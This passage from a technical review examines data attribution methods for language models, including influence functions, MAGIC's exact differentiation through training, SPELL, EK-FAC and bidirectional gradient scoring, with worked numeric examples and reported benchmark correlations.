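As in fact retrieval, these labels don't show which examples influenced the answer. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had selected, and the hidden-state selections gave better models for emotion and grammar. This suggests that those examples make better training data, but it is only indirect evidence of where the original model learned its answers.

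Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the failures. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so the correction has almost no effect. They derive this from the Hessian's low rank, which means that the loss is flat in most directions. But low rank isn't enough. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and zero in the others, and the damping is 0.1, the inverse multiplies the gradient by about 0.1 in the curved direction and by 10 in the flat ones, so the correction still matters. It has little effect only if the damping is large compared with all the curvatures. This may have happened in their experiments, since LiSSA gave nearly the same results as the plain dot product.

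They also found that accuracy was unstable as fine-tuning converged, which fits the earlier evidence on saturation. Their third reason is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because they multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient, which takes the direction of the change into account. If the query's gradient is (1, 0), a change of (0.13, 0) affects the loss and a change of (0, 0.13) doesn't, although both have the same length.

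### One training run or many

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. Suppose removing a document lowers the log-odds of "Warsaw" by 0.02 on average, but the log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. To measure the average effect with a standard error of 0.01, we would need 5,000 runs with the document and 5,000 without it. The difference between a single pair of runs would mostly reflect their random initial parameters and example order.

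Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the problem by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat{f}$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the result of training on a given dataset. A better attribution method can reduce only the first term, because the variance comes from the training procedure.

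Sindlinger and colleagues cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) on how sensitive the effect of removing one example is to randomness in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use distributional attribution, which looks at how training data affects the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. For example, suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7 in every run that includes a certain document. Without the document, the probability is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half. The average is 0.7 either way, but the document affects how reliably the model learns the fact.

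Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix every random choice and ask how this model would have turned out with different data. The variance is then zero, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. The result applies only to that run, and a document's score may partly reflect when it appeared in training. Averaging over several runs estimates the effect on the training procedure, but each run needs its own calculation.

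### Differentiating through training

We can avoid assuming a minimum by treating the whole training run as a function that takes the weights of the training examples and returns the final loss on the query. SOURCE, a 2024 method, approximates the derivative of this function. MAGIC computes it exactly, using the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025).

Let every training example have a weight $w_i$, normally 1. With plain gradient descent, the step from time $t$ to $t+1$ uses a batch $B_t$ of examples:

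$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla L(\theta_t, z_i)$$

MAGIC then works as follows:

1. Run the training and save enough states to reconstruct every step.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. Call it $\Delta_T$.
3. Go backwards through the steps. At each one, give every example in the batch the contribution $-\eta \nabla L(\theta_t, z_i) \cdot \Delta_{t+1}$, then compute $\Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's total loss.
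4. Add up each example's contributions.

The total is the rate at which the query's final loss changes with the example's weight, so it is negative for an example that helped. The calculation resembles TracIn, but TracIn multiplies the training gradient by the query's gradient at the same checkpoint, whereas $\Delta_{t+1}$ also accounts for how later training altered the example's change to the parameters. For example, if the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 5, every later step halves an earlier change, so ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth, while TracIn would still count the whole change.

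Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and calculating the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. The tests fixed the randomness in training, which favours MAGIC because methods that don't follow the particular run can't predict effects specific to it.

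In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues repeated the test with 500 queries. For the image classifier, the average correlation was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

These results show that gradients can predict the effect of removing training examples, at least in fine-tuning. Much of the error in the usual scores must therefore come from computing gradients at too few points in training or from crude approximations. But MAGIC still predicts the effect of a removal from a slope, and it becomes less accurate as a larger share of the data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature in the effect of the data weights.

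The same problem can arise with a single sentence. The toy model gives "Warsaw" the probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. If it starts at $w = 0$ and trains on one sentence for 100 steps with a learning rate of 1, $w$ rises to about 4.6 and the probability to 0.99. The exact derivative through training predicts that removing the sentence would lower $w$ by about 1. The actual drop would be about 4.6, because $w$ would have stayed at zero without the sentence. An influence function also predicts a drop of about 1 without damping, and only 0.09 with damping of 0.1.

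Removing random subsets of the corpus hardly tests what happens when every source of a fact is missing. If fifty sentences state Curie's birthplace, a random 1 per cent of the corpus will contain 0.5 of them on average, and almost never all fifty. A high correlation in such tests is therefore good evidence about small changes spread over the corpus, but much weaker evidence about the effect of removing all fifty sentences.

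### The price of an exact derivative

One MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each query requires a separate calculation. For the image classifier, one calculation took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single query. But running MAGIC on the 5,415 facts that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced with TrackStar would take as much computation as 16,000 to 27,000 training runs.

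Chen and colleagues reduce the number of calculations by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so adding the final gradients of several queries and going backwards once gives the sum of their influence scores. Their method, SPELL, chooses a series of such combinations and estimates each query's scores from the results. With 100 backward calculations for 500 queries, its estimates had a correlation with retraining of 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model. SPELL was more accurate than the alternatives they tried with the same number of calculations, but much less accurate than MAGIC.

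MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* describes how to modify them and applies the method to models with up to two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom use a simpler solution. They train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, so the scores exclude everything the model learned in those steps. The language-model experiments with MAGIC all trace fine-tuning data, so they don't show that the method could find the source of a fact in a full pretraining run.

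### Better curvature and more steps

Improving the Hessian approximation takes less computation than following the whole run. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and obtained estimates competitive with those of slower iterative methods. This result supports the approximation of $H^{-1}$, but it doesn't show that the estimates match retraining.

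Sindlinger and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues (2025) found lower approximation error with K-FAC and EK-FAC than with no curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a fine-tuning study in which EK-FAC estimated the effect of removing one example more accurately than TrackStar did, and another in which it often did no better than plain gradients. Better curvature doesn't remove every source of error. In the iris experiment, the correlation without weight decay was only 0.508 even with the exact Hessian (plus slight damping). But in the retraining experiment of Yu and colleagues, removing the examples EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy far more than removing those the plain dot product chose. Better curvature can evidently help to find influential examples even if the estimated size of each effect is wrong.

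Another method takes several real steps from the final parameters. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, starting from a sentence the model generated. They take ten steps of gradient descent on one copy of the model, which makes it better at predicting the sentence, and ten steps of gradient ascent on another copy, which makes it worse. They precondition each step with a diagonal Fisher matrix, then score each training passage by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

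If the steps are very small, this is an influence function with a diagonal curvature matrix and without its sign. Larger steps can move the model out of saturation. In the toy model at a probability of 0.99, ten ascent steps with a learning rate of 10 reduce $w$ from 4.6 to 2.4, while ten descent steps only raise it to 5.3. This may be why ascent worked better than descent when Berdoz and colleagues tried each alone.

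They evaluated the rankings with the extra training step that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues had used for TrackStar, but trained on all the top passages together. They then measured the relative change in the generated sentence's probability. On Wikipedia abstracts, the change was 77 per cent for their method's top 20 passages, compared with 68 for BM25's, 10 for TrackStar's and 9 for random passages. For the single top passage, BM25 did better, with 159 per cent against 134. These figures ignore the direction of the change, so a passage that makes the sentence less likely also counts in favour of the method that chose it. TrackStar's scores are signed, which may put it at a disadvantage.

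Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model without the passages ranked highest for four sentences generated in the style of literary texts. The loss on those sentences rose most when they removed the passages their own method had chosen. This evidence is more relevant, but four sentences is a very small sample. The method also computes the loss of every training passage twice for each query, which would be impractical for a large pretraining corpus.

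### Why a good trace of the data doesn't locate the fact

Even if MAGIC predicted every retraining result perfectly, it wouldn't show where the model stores a fact. Suppose two models learn Curie's birthplace from the same sentence, but one stores the fact in a single layer and the other across all its layers. Removing the sentence from training could have the same effect on both models' answers, and the sentence should then get the same score for both.

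MAGIC computes a number for every parameter in each $\Delta_t$ on the way to its scores, but the largest numbers don't reliably show where the fact is stored. $\Delta_T$ is the query's gradient at the final parameters, so it changes if we rescale a pair of matrices without changing the model's answers. The earlier $\Delta_t$ describe how small changes to the parameters at time $t$ would have affected the final answer, and later training may have moved the information elsewhere.
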